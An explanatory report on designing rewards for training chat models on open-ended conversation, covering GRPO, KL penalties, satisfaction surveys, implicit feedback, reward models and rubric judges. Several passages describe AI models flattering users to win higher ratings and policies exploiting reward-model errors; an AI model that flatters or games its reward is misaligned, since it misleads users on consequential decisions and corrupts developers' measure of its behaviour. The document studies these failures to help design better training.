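# Reward design for open-ended conversation: from user satisfaction to a training signal

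## Why conversation has no answer key, and what a reward must do

Reward design is the part of training a language model that determines which outputs count as good. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. At this stage, the model learns what its developers intend only through the reward. A short program can compute the reward for an answer to a maths problem, but no program can do so for a reply to a user who asks whether to quit their job. Most methods for training models on open-ended conversation try to work around this problem.

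The program that scores maths answers is very simple. The one used in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a comparison of training on checkable and open-ended tasks, extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a stored reference. A match scores 1, a mismatch scores 0, and a reply with no recognisable final answer scores −0.5. Scoring code works much the same way, with tests in place of the reference answer.

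The job question has no reference answer. Staying may be right for one user and wrong for another who typed the same opening message, and the best first reply may well be a question. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success in open-ended tasks as ambiguous and multidimensional, because very different replies can all be valid and a single reply can satisfy one part of a request while missing another. Whatever would settle the matter also happens months later, outside the conversation. Such questions are fairly common. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic researchers sampled a million conversations with the company's Claude models and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, about a quarter of them on careers. The researchers could not tell from the transcripts what people did with the advice.

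In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) acknowledges that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots. Developers therefore optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. The proxy is usually some form of human approval, often as predicted by a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's judgments.

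### From a number to a changed model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy: a rule that takes the conversation so far and gives a probability for each possible next reply. One reply, together with the user message it answers, makes a turn. Rewards can arrive after every turn or only once, at the end. Since a good question in the first turn may pay off only in the fourth, the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given turn $t$ onwards:

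$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They count in full at $\gamma = 1$, while at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward three turns away counts for about 73% of its value.

Most training on human feedback does not use this sum. In the standard set-up, as Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one reply. The next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model has just written, so the return is the reward for that one reply. In a real conversation, the reply affects the next prompt. A reply that praises the user's plan changes what the user asks next, and perhaps what they do after the conversation.

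A raw return is hard to learn from. If users rate conversations from 1 to 5, every rating is positive, and a naive update would make every sampled reply more likely, the bad ones only a little less so than the good ones. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what a typical attempt would have scored. The difference is the advantage, $A_t$, and it drives the update:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

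Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $s_t$ for the conversation so far and $a_t$ for the reply. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make this reply more probable. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, and a negative one in the opposite direction. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the reply makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average.

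### GRPO: the group as its own baseline

Where does the baseline come from? The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict the return, and that network is usually about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy makes $G$ attempts from the same starting point, each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the group supplies the yardstick:

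$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt then gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits how much an update can gain from changing the probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the method to large-scale training of reasoning models.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more for ratings than for maths. Suppose four attempts earn ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5. The mean is 4.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the last attempt's advantage is 1.73. If they earn 1, 1, 1 and 5 instead, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1.73, and the last attempt's advantage is again 1.73. A one-point difference, which could be due to a user's mood, moves the model as much as the difference between a useless conversation and an excellent one. Lambert discusses the same bias in maths, where it can help. When only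 one attempt in 64 finds the right answer, that attempt gets an advantage of nearly 8, and a rare success on a hard problem is worth learning from. A rare high rating from a user is weaker evidence of success. Because of this bias, some variants of GRPO drop the division and only subtract the mean.

If all the attempts score the same, the reward has no effect. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (by the usual convention for a group with no spread), which makes the gradient zero too. A satisfaction scale on which most people tick 4 will produce many such groups.

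GRPO also assumes that many responses can be sampled from the same starting point. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers to each maths question, but a real user cannot hold the same conversation 64 times in the same state of mind. This is one reason developers turn to user simulators, which are language models that play the user.

### Goodhart's law and the KL penalty

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart and lists four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two are the easiest to see in conversation. In the regressional case, ratings are an imperfect proxy for quality, so choosing the highest-rated replies also favours those whose ratings happen to overstate their quality. In the extremal case, the optimiser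 moves to replies unlike any that people judged, where a high score may no longer indicate quality. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the score, but the score only approximates the goal.

The standard brake is a penalty on distance from the starting model. Training maximises

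$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over replies that the new policy produces, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It grows large when the new policy often gives replies that the old one would almost never have given. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price.

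*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the result as a tilt of the reference policy toward replies with high reward. The exact optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so with $\beta = 0.5$ a reply that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of about 7 in relative probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. A strong penalty keeps the policy among replies of the sort on which the reward model was trained. Without one, as the same treatise warns, training can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that exploit the reward model's errors.

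GRPO normally adds the penalty to the training loss, while older methods subtract it from the reward. The DeepSeek-R1 team periodically reset the reference to the latest policy. This limits how fast the model changes, but does much less to limit how far it ends up from the starting model. Many developers of reasoning models have switched the penalty off, which is easier to defend when the reward comes from checking an answer than when it comes from predicting approval. No value of $\beta$ can fix a reward that favors the wrong behavior. If flattery scores well and the starting model already flatters a little, the optimal policy under the formula above flatters more.

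### Four meanings of a good conversation

Which way should the reward point? People who write about chatbots tend to run four things together.

Satisfaction in the moment is how the user feels about the exchange during it or just after. Thumbs-up buttons and end-of-chat ratings record it. It works well for many tasks. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that approval works when success can be judged immediately, as with a clear explanation or a piece of working code.

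Engagement is behaviour, such as how long the user stays and whether they return next week. It is easy to measure but ambiguous. A person may come back because the advice helped, or because it didn't and they still have the problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models the user of an online platform as two selves, one impulsive and one long-run, and treats the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Clicks and viewing time partly reflect the impulsive self. Even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can go wrong in this model, because it interprets their behaviour as if it came from a single consistent self.

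Satisfaction on reflection is the verdict that the long-run self would give, after some distance or after seeing how things turned out.

Welfare is how the person's life actually goes. Anderson and colleagues define well-being as the extent to which an interaction supports someone's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, beyond improving their mood. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is not a bad answer once, but repeated for weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and that harm wouldn't show up in a rating of any single reply. Welfare can also differ from how people judge their choices on reflection, since people look back contentedly on poor decisions and regret sensible risks that happened to fail.

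The history of recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for users, is a warning against using engagement to measure users' long-term interests. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) recount how platforms first optimised for clicks and likes, recognised that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, and moved to "long-term value". But the platforms measured that value mostly by retention and continued use, which are still forms of engagement.

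There is less direct evidence on chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots over time and found that more intensive early use was associated with continued heavy use, which was in turn associated with lower well-being later. The standardised indirect effects were tiny (−0.02 to −0.03, with p-values from 0.025 to 0.048), and early use had no significant direct association with later well-being. An observational result this small cannot show that the chatbots did harm, but it gives developers a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit.

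### Two conversations about quitting a job

This report uses one small example from here on, with invented numbers. Two users open by asking whether to quit their jobs, and both start with a satisfaction of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasts four turns, and each user gives a rating out of 5 at the end. In conversation A, the model flatters the user by calling the plan brave and the user's instincts sound. In conversation B, it asks hard questions, such as how much the user has saved or what exactly has gone wrong at work.

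| | Start | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | After turn 4 | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flatters) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B (asks hard questions) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5 |

Flattery of this kind is a recognised fault in deployed models. Anthropic's examples of what Claude should avoid include telling a user that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". *Substance over Style* (2025), a study of conversational coaching agents, found something similar to the early dip in conversation B. Helping users explore the motivation behind their goals was associated with lower satisfaction, and some participants praised the depth of one agent's "why" questions but still ranked it low. The user in conversation B comes round before the rating is due, but many users would not. Neither rating measures whether leaving the job was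 wise.

To train on conversations like these, a designer has to make three choices. One is what to measure, which could be the satisfaction shown in the table, signs of it in the user's behaviour, a judge's opinion of the replies, or a verdict collected months later.

A reward designer must also decide when to score. Suppose A and B form a GRPO group of two. If the reward is the final rating, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1. If the reward is instead the sum of satisfaction after each turn, A totals 2.5 and B totals 2.3. The advantages swap signs, and the same two conversations now train the model to flatter.

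The last is how to keep the score meaningful once the model is trained to raise it. A rating scale that worked on the starting model's replies may stop working after thousands of updates aimed at raising the ratings.

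## What users reveal about their satisfaction

Researchers were predicting satisfaction from dialogue logs long before chatbots gave career advice. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T looked for a way to compare spoken dialogue agents, such as those that give callers train times. One agent might get more journeys right while another took half as long, and designers had no principled way to decide which mattered more. PARADISE lets users' own ratings decide. The score of a dialogue is

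$$\text{Score} = \alpha\, z(\kappa) - \big[\, w_1\, z(c_1) + w_2\, z(c_2) + \dots + w_n\, z(c_n) \,\big]$$

$\kappa$ measures task success by how often the details exchanged in the dialogue (departure city, arrival city, time) match those the task called for, corrected for chance. It is 0 for chance-level matching and 1 for perfect matching. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. The function $z$ converts each quantity to standard deviations from its mean, which makes the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ comparable. To find the weights, researchers survey users after a set of dialogues and regress their ratings on success and costs. The fitted formula can then predict satisfaction in new dialogues without a survey.

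Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 users, in which success and repairs explained 92% of the variance in ratings. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999) applied PARADISE to real users of a working system and reported that speech recognition accuracy, task success and elapsed time explained only 55%. Walker and colleagues warned against reusing weights from one task or system in another.

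The method is still in use. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, asked programmers to work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and judge whether a medical records system met requirements drawn from US health privacy law. They started with 21 candidate predictors, fitted them to 32 dialogues, and removed the insignificant ones until three were left:

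$$\text{predicted } z(\text{satisfaction}) = -0.583\, z(\text{words per reply}) - 0.485\, z(\text{informing turns}) + 0.422\, z(\text{proactive turns})$$

Task success was the last predictor dropped from the model (p = 0.134). Participants rated the assistant's verdicts, reasoning and code references 3.27 to 3.34 out of 4 on average, but its scores against expert answers ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect. One participant strongly agreed with an answer that confused resetting a password with creating one.

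With only 32 dialogues, the study could easily have missed a real effect of correctness. The coefficient on informing turns may also mostly reflect dialogue length, since their number correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns. But the gap between ratings and accuracy does not depend on the regression. The researchers warn against optimising an agent for their function, because doing so would make wrong answers more convincing.

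### Surveys, thumbs and emoji

Study participants answer satisfaction surveys because it is part of the job, but ordinary users mostly ignore them. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* a response rate of about 2% on a large commercial recommendation platform, where only one interaction in thousands came with a survey answer. Chatbot users may respond more or less often, but interrupting every conversation with a questionnaire would be tiresome.

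Users who answer are also unrepresentative. Most of the answers on that platform were at the high end of the scale, and the researchers suspect that people respond more often about things they liked. *USM* (2024), which modelled survey responses on another video platform, found that one of the best predictors of whether a user would submit an answer was how many surveys they had submitted before. A model trained on raw survey answers therefore learns disproportionately from habitual survey-takers.

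A survey about a whole conversation also cannot identify which reply pleased or annoyed the user, as *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) points out. When people rate from memory, they tend to give the last few turns extra weight, which is a problem for end-of-dialogue rewards. The survey comes too early to cover what happened when the user took the advice, which is the reason for hindsight ratings.

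In the laboratory, researchers can get around the first of these problems by asking users more often. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes an experiment in which users rated the dialogue from 1 to 5 on a number pad after every turn. The closest equivalent in a deployed product is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which lets users judge a single reply with one click. The click gives no reason, so a thumbs-down for a factual error looks the same as one for an unwelcome truth. Clicking is also voluntary, and Christakopoulou and colleagues preferred surveys to likes and dismissals partly because most users never touch those buttons, whereas the platform could show its survey to everyone. Emoji reactions let users express a wider range of feelings, but users may choose a heart because a reply was warm as much as because it was helpful. This matters because Meta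 has used Love reactions as a training signal.

### What users type next

A user's next message in a conversation often bears on the last reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such messages to build a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). They started from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and used the language model GPT-4o to sort the user messages.

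| Type of user message | Share | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | Nothing yet |
| New request | 40.40% | The last answer was fine, or the user gave up on it |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | The user wanted something different, or something more |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | The answer failed for some unstated reason |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | The user was pleased enough to mention it |

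Complaints and corrections outnumber praise by about 20 to 1, so this signal skews negative, whereas surveys skew positive. After the fifth turn, users retry an earlier request and give feedback in 83% of their messages.

To turn re-attempts with feedback into training data, the researchers gave the model its earlier reply and the user's follow-up, such as "Could you provide more details?", and had it write an improved version. The rewrite and the original formed a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better. The researchers discarded pairs of poor overall quality and pairs in which a reward model scored the rewrite below the original. They then trained the model to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, given the conversation and a summary of the user's tastes drawn from earlier chats. For requests with no useful follow-up, a second version of RLHI sampled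 64 replies and used a reward model, given the same summary, to pick the best and worst.

OpenAI's o3 model judged each new reply against ChatGPT's original on held-out conversations. The untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of comparisons, and the model trained on rewrites won 52.0%. Ten human raters preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

The users' feedback accounts for roughly 6 of the 20 points gained, since training on fresh replies that the model wrote without seeing the feedback already brought the win rate to 46.3%. Filtering mattered even more, because real feedback includes harmful requests and instructions that contradict earlier ones. Without filtering, training on rewrites added only 2.5 points. To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, the researchers had Llama reconstruct the assistant's side of each conversation, so the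 users had complained about different replies from the ones the model learned to fix.

Praise is a riskier signal than it seems. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts whose replies received positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly sampled prompts. Some users praise the model for doing something it should have refused. The study then used only negative feedback for training.

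### What users think and do not type

A user's next message shows only what they chose to write. To learn what users leave out, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, recruited 1,058 people through Prolific and had each do two everyday tasks they chose with a chatbot. As they chatted, participants noted why they sent a message or how they felt about a reply. The chatbot never saw these notes, and participants did not know which of 20 models they were using. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes.

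In one example, a nervous first-time traveller asks for help preparing for a trip and gets a standard checklist. They privately find it generic and note that it ignores the conference they are travelling for. Their next message asks only for a structured breakdown, which reads like ordinary interest.

Users' messages usually revealed little of what they privately thought of the previous reply. A language model scored how well each message covered the user's private reaction, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), and the average was 2.00. Three leading models, asked to infer the reaction from the conversation and the user's next message, averaged 2.54 on a similar scale. Users' private thoughts contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, while their messages in the same conversations contained 450. Satisfaction was even less visible in the messages. Plain approval made up 72% of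 private reactions, but users mostly went on to extend the task whatever they had thought of the last reply, so continuing the conversation is weak evidence that they liked the reply.

The study's design could explain some of this gap. Participants who have just written a complaint in a private box may see less need to repeat it to the chatbot, and Jin, Li and colleagues acknowledge that asking for thoughts can change the interaction. Using these private thoughts instead of messages to guide rewrites raised a small model's win rate on a standard benchmark from 43.6% to 48.1%, although the thoughts also supplied more than twice as many complaints to learn from.

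*ThoughtTrace* also raises a doubt about the WildChat figures. Its classifier labelled 57% of user messages as extending or building on the previous task and only 2.9% as re-attempts or revisions, compared with 26.51% in WildChat. Better models and different users may explain part of the difference. But the RLHI category also included messages that refined a request or added clarification, and a request for more detail could fit either category. If many "re-attempts" are really follow-ups from satisfied users, RLHI marks some good replies as the worse reply in a pair.

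### Rephrasing, leaving and returning

Every user leaves a behavioural record, even those who never rate anything, but it is hard to interpret. A user who sends the same prompt again probably disliked the answer, but may just want a second version of a poem. Someone who leaves may have got what they came for or given up, and a return visit is just as ambiguous. More than 60% of WildChat conversations end after a single reply, so there is no next message to help show whether the user was satisfied. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) looked for usable behavioural signals, such as the length of the user's next message, in the logs of BlenderBot, a public chatbot.

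*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) combines many such clues in a method called TRACE. It starts from a finding in OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use that classifiers reading the text agreed only marginally with human ratings of satisfaction. People may do little better, since human annotators in that study agreed on the quality of interactions with a $\kappa$ of just 0.13, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*.

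TRACE converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and treats the conversation as a path through that space. It computes several dozen features from the path and the timestamps. These include how similar the model's replies are to one another (a sign of being stuck), how far each reply lies from the message it answers, whether that distance grows, and how long the pauses are. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicts a satisfaction score from these features.

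The data came from about 2,100 conversations that paid participants had rated on a five-point scale. For each of 76 users, the researchers trained the model on everyone else's data and tested whether it could predict which of two conversations that user had rated higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dynamics only (TRACE) | 68.20% |
| Language model reading the transcript | 70.04% |
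| Both combined | 80.17% |

The difference between TRACE and the language model is not statistically significant, but combining them clearly beats using either alone. TRACE did better on brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%), and the language model did better on accessibility support, where users tend to state their satisfaction more openly. The comparison somewhat favours TRACE, because its random forest learned from other users' ratings while the language model had only a carefully tuned prompt. Several of TRACE's features also measure distance from a goal that participants had written down, which ordinary users don't supply.

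The link between behaviour and satisfaction depended on the task. Longer conversations went with lower satisfaction in troubleshooting, but showed no such linear relationship in brainstorming. A reward that penalised length everywhere would train a model to cut short exploratory conversations that people enjoy. Gooding and Grefenstette tested TRACE only as a predictor and did not train a chatbot against it. A chatbot trained that way could learn to vary its wording, which would lower the repetition score without helping the user make progress.

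### The users who never answer

Conversation A, in which the model flatters a user who wants to quit their job, ended with a rating of 2. Ratings like this are the most likely to be missing from the training data, because a user who feels misled may close the window without leaving one. The data would then include ratings only from the flattered users who left happy.

A hypothetical example shows how large this non-response bias can be. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 4% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users answer the survey. The developer gets 28 good answers and 12 bad ones, and correctly estimates satisfaction at 70%. Then an update makes dissatisfied users leave sooner, and their response rate falls to 1%. The developer now gets 28 good answers and 3 bad ones, so the estimate rises to 90% although nobody is happier. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) addresses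 this problem in experiments that compare two versions of a product, where the versions may differ in who responds as well as in how users feel.

One remedy is inverse propensity weighting. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) applied it to recommendations. The method weights each answer in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that such a user would respond. In the example, each good answer gets a weight of 25 and each bad one a weight of 100, which restores the totals of 700 and 300. But the developer has to estimate $p$ from recorded data, such as past survey responses. If those data don't help identify dissatisfied users, every user gets the same $p$ of 3.1% and the estimate stays at 90%.

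Imputation, the other common remedy, fills in the missing answers. Christakopoulou and colleagues (2025) trained a network on completed surveys to predict, from a user's history and the item shown, whether the user would give it 4 or 5 stars. They then multiplied the recommender's usual engagement reward by the predicted probability of satisfaction, or set the reward to zero if that probability was below 0.75. The cut-off was important because multiplying by the raw probability alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

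Imputation assumes that users who did not answer felt the same as those who did, when the network treats the users and items as similar. The researchers gave unsatisfied answers three to five times the weight in training so that the network would not predict satisfaction everywhere. They then calibrated its predictions to the distribution of the answers they had received, which restores the respondents' average, including any bias in who responded.

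In a live test lasting over a month, five-star answers rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Those figures again come from survey respondents, but dismissals, which the network had not used, also fell by 3.03%. This suggests the gain was real, if small. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar survey-trained model for short videos and lists sparse and biased answers among its challenges.

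Missing ratings are harder to impute for chatbots than for videos. Thousands of people may watch the same video, and a few of their ratings help predict how the rest would have rated it. But no two users have the same conversation about quitting a job, so a network would have to infer each missing rating from the text and rhythm of the conversation, which are incomplete evidence of what the user thought.

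## Turning judgments into a number: comparisons, ratings and written criteria

During training the policy writes replies that no user has seen, so a developer needs a function that takes any conversation and reply and returns a score. Developers can fit this function to people's choices between pairs of replies, or to yes-or-no reactions such as a thumbs up or down. They can also write down what a good reply should contain and have a language model check each reply against that description. These methods can favour different replies even when they draw on the same people's opinions.

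### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

In a comparison, a person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score $r$, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

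Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To build the reward model, as Lambert describes, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. Training then minimises

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a reply that asks the user who wants to quit a hard question and 0.2 to a flattering reply. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the hard question and 1.31 if the annotator chose the flattery. The correction to the score gap is 2.7 times as large in the second case.

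Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Adding any amount that depends on the conversation $x$ but not on the reply changes neither, so the data cannot determine that amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends checking a reward model against choices it has not seen, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. A score of 1.2 may belong to the better of two bad replies. Statisticians who need unique scores impose a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does.

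For single replies, GRPO removes the unknown offset by subtracting the group mean, because every attempt starts from the same $x$. But in longer conversations, the attempts have different histories after the first turn, so each later score has its own offset. Adding up the scores across turns therefore includes these offsets in the total.

Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank replies correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several replies, but GRPO also uses the distances between scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three replies in the same order as 0, 1 and 10, yet the middle reply's advantage is 0 in the first case and −0.59 in the second.

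### Yes-or-no reactions

Thumbs and emoji arrive one reply at a time, so there is no pair to compare. A developer can instead train a classifier to output $p$, the probability of a positive reaction, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\big[\,\ell \ln p + (1-\ell)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a positive reaction and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the user does react positively and 2.30 if not. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) trained such a classifier on 94,428 thumbs from a chatbot's ordinary users. One version dropped users whose votes disagreed too often with the classifier's predictions. This gets rid of pranksters, and probably of some sincere users with unusual tastes.

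With emoji reactions, $\ell = 0$ usually means that the user did nothing. The classifier therefore predicts whether a user will both like a reply and react to it, so of two equally useful replies, the one more likely to get a heart scores higher.

Positive reactions can also be very rare. When Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained on heart reactions for *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, only about 0.1% of messages had one, and the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. There is a good statistical reason for doing this. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) show that rare positives carry more information than negatives, and that each extra negative adds less and less. But a classifier trained on the altered mix learns the wrong base rate. For logistic regression, King and Zeng give the resulting shift in log-odds as

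$$\Delta = \ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the true share of positives and $\bar{y}$ the share in the training data. Going from 0.1% to 10% gives $\Delta = 4.7$, which multiplies the odds by 111. A reply with a true 0.1% chance of a heart comes out at 10%, and one with a 1% chance comes out at 53%.

The replies keep their order, but a gap of 0.9 percentage points has grown to 43. The change matters if the developer adds the output to other rewards at a fixed weight or reads it as a forecast. Subtracting $\Delta$ from the log-odds undoes the shift. A developer who uses the log-odds as the reward in GRPO can skip this correction, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any constant.

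The formula is exact only for a correctly specified logistic model, but it works on real data. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant. They rebalanced the training data from about 19% malignant cases to 50%. The predicted log-odds were then 1.32 to 1.50 too high, close to the formula's 1.44, and the models ranked patients no better than without rebalancing. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) restored accurate probabilities with one extra fitting step on held-out data, but the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which recalibration did not always work.

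### Written criteria and an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score replies. The simplest version asks it for a mark out of 10. A rubric replaces that single question with a list of criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or unmet. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

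where $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label them essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). The wording of a pitfall is positive ("avoids misinformation"), so that a reply earns the points by steering clear of it.

The instructions in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) call for each criterion to be a single pass-or-fail test tied to the user's request, and they ban words like "good" and "high-quality". *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) derives criteria from failures by generating replies of varying quality and having a model list the ways they go wrong.

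Here is an invented rubric for the first reply to a user who asks whether to quit their job, applied to the first replies in conversations A (flattery) and B (hard questions).

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how long the user could live on their savings | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Asks what exactly has gone wrong at work | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Raises an option between staying and quitting | 0.7 | No | No |
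| Acknowledges how the user feels | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids endorsing the plan before knowing the circumstances | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Score (points out of 3.6) | | 0.08 | 0.72 |

A sum loses information, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Here, a neutral reply that only asks about savings earns 1.9 points, the same as a neutral reply that asks about work and acknowledges feelings but ignores money. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of 10. This worked better than the fixed sum, but it is harder to see how the judge arrived at the mark.

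The rubric also goes out of date during the conversation. By the fourth turn the user has already discussed their savings, so a criterion that rewards asking about them would now reward an annoying question. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about emotional support and adapts its criteria to the state of the dialogue.

### Results of training on rubrics

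Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
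| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from the reference answer, which adds nearly 8 points without any rubric. The job question has no reference answer, so the relevant row is the one at 32.0%, which is still well above the bare mark. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt. The researchers left dialogue for future work.

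*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* comes closer to everyday use because it draws on 130,000 requests from WildChat, although it excludes conversations longer than two turns. A large judge model scored each reply on each criterion 25 times from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Short programs helped with things that language models count badly, such as letters. Checklist training raised the policy's score on InFoBench, a test of following instructions, from 78.1% to 84.1%, while training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1%. Checklist training was the only method to improve scores on all five benchmarks, but a conventional reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, which tests general chat.

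Rubicon is a model trained on more than 10,000 rubrics. It gained 5.2 points on humanities-focused benchmarks from only 5,000 training examples, according to Bessi's (2025) summary of *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*.

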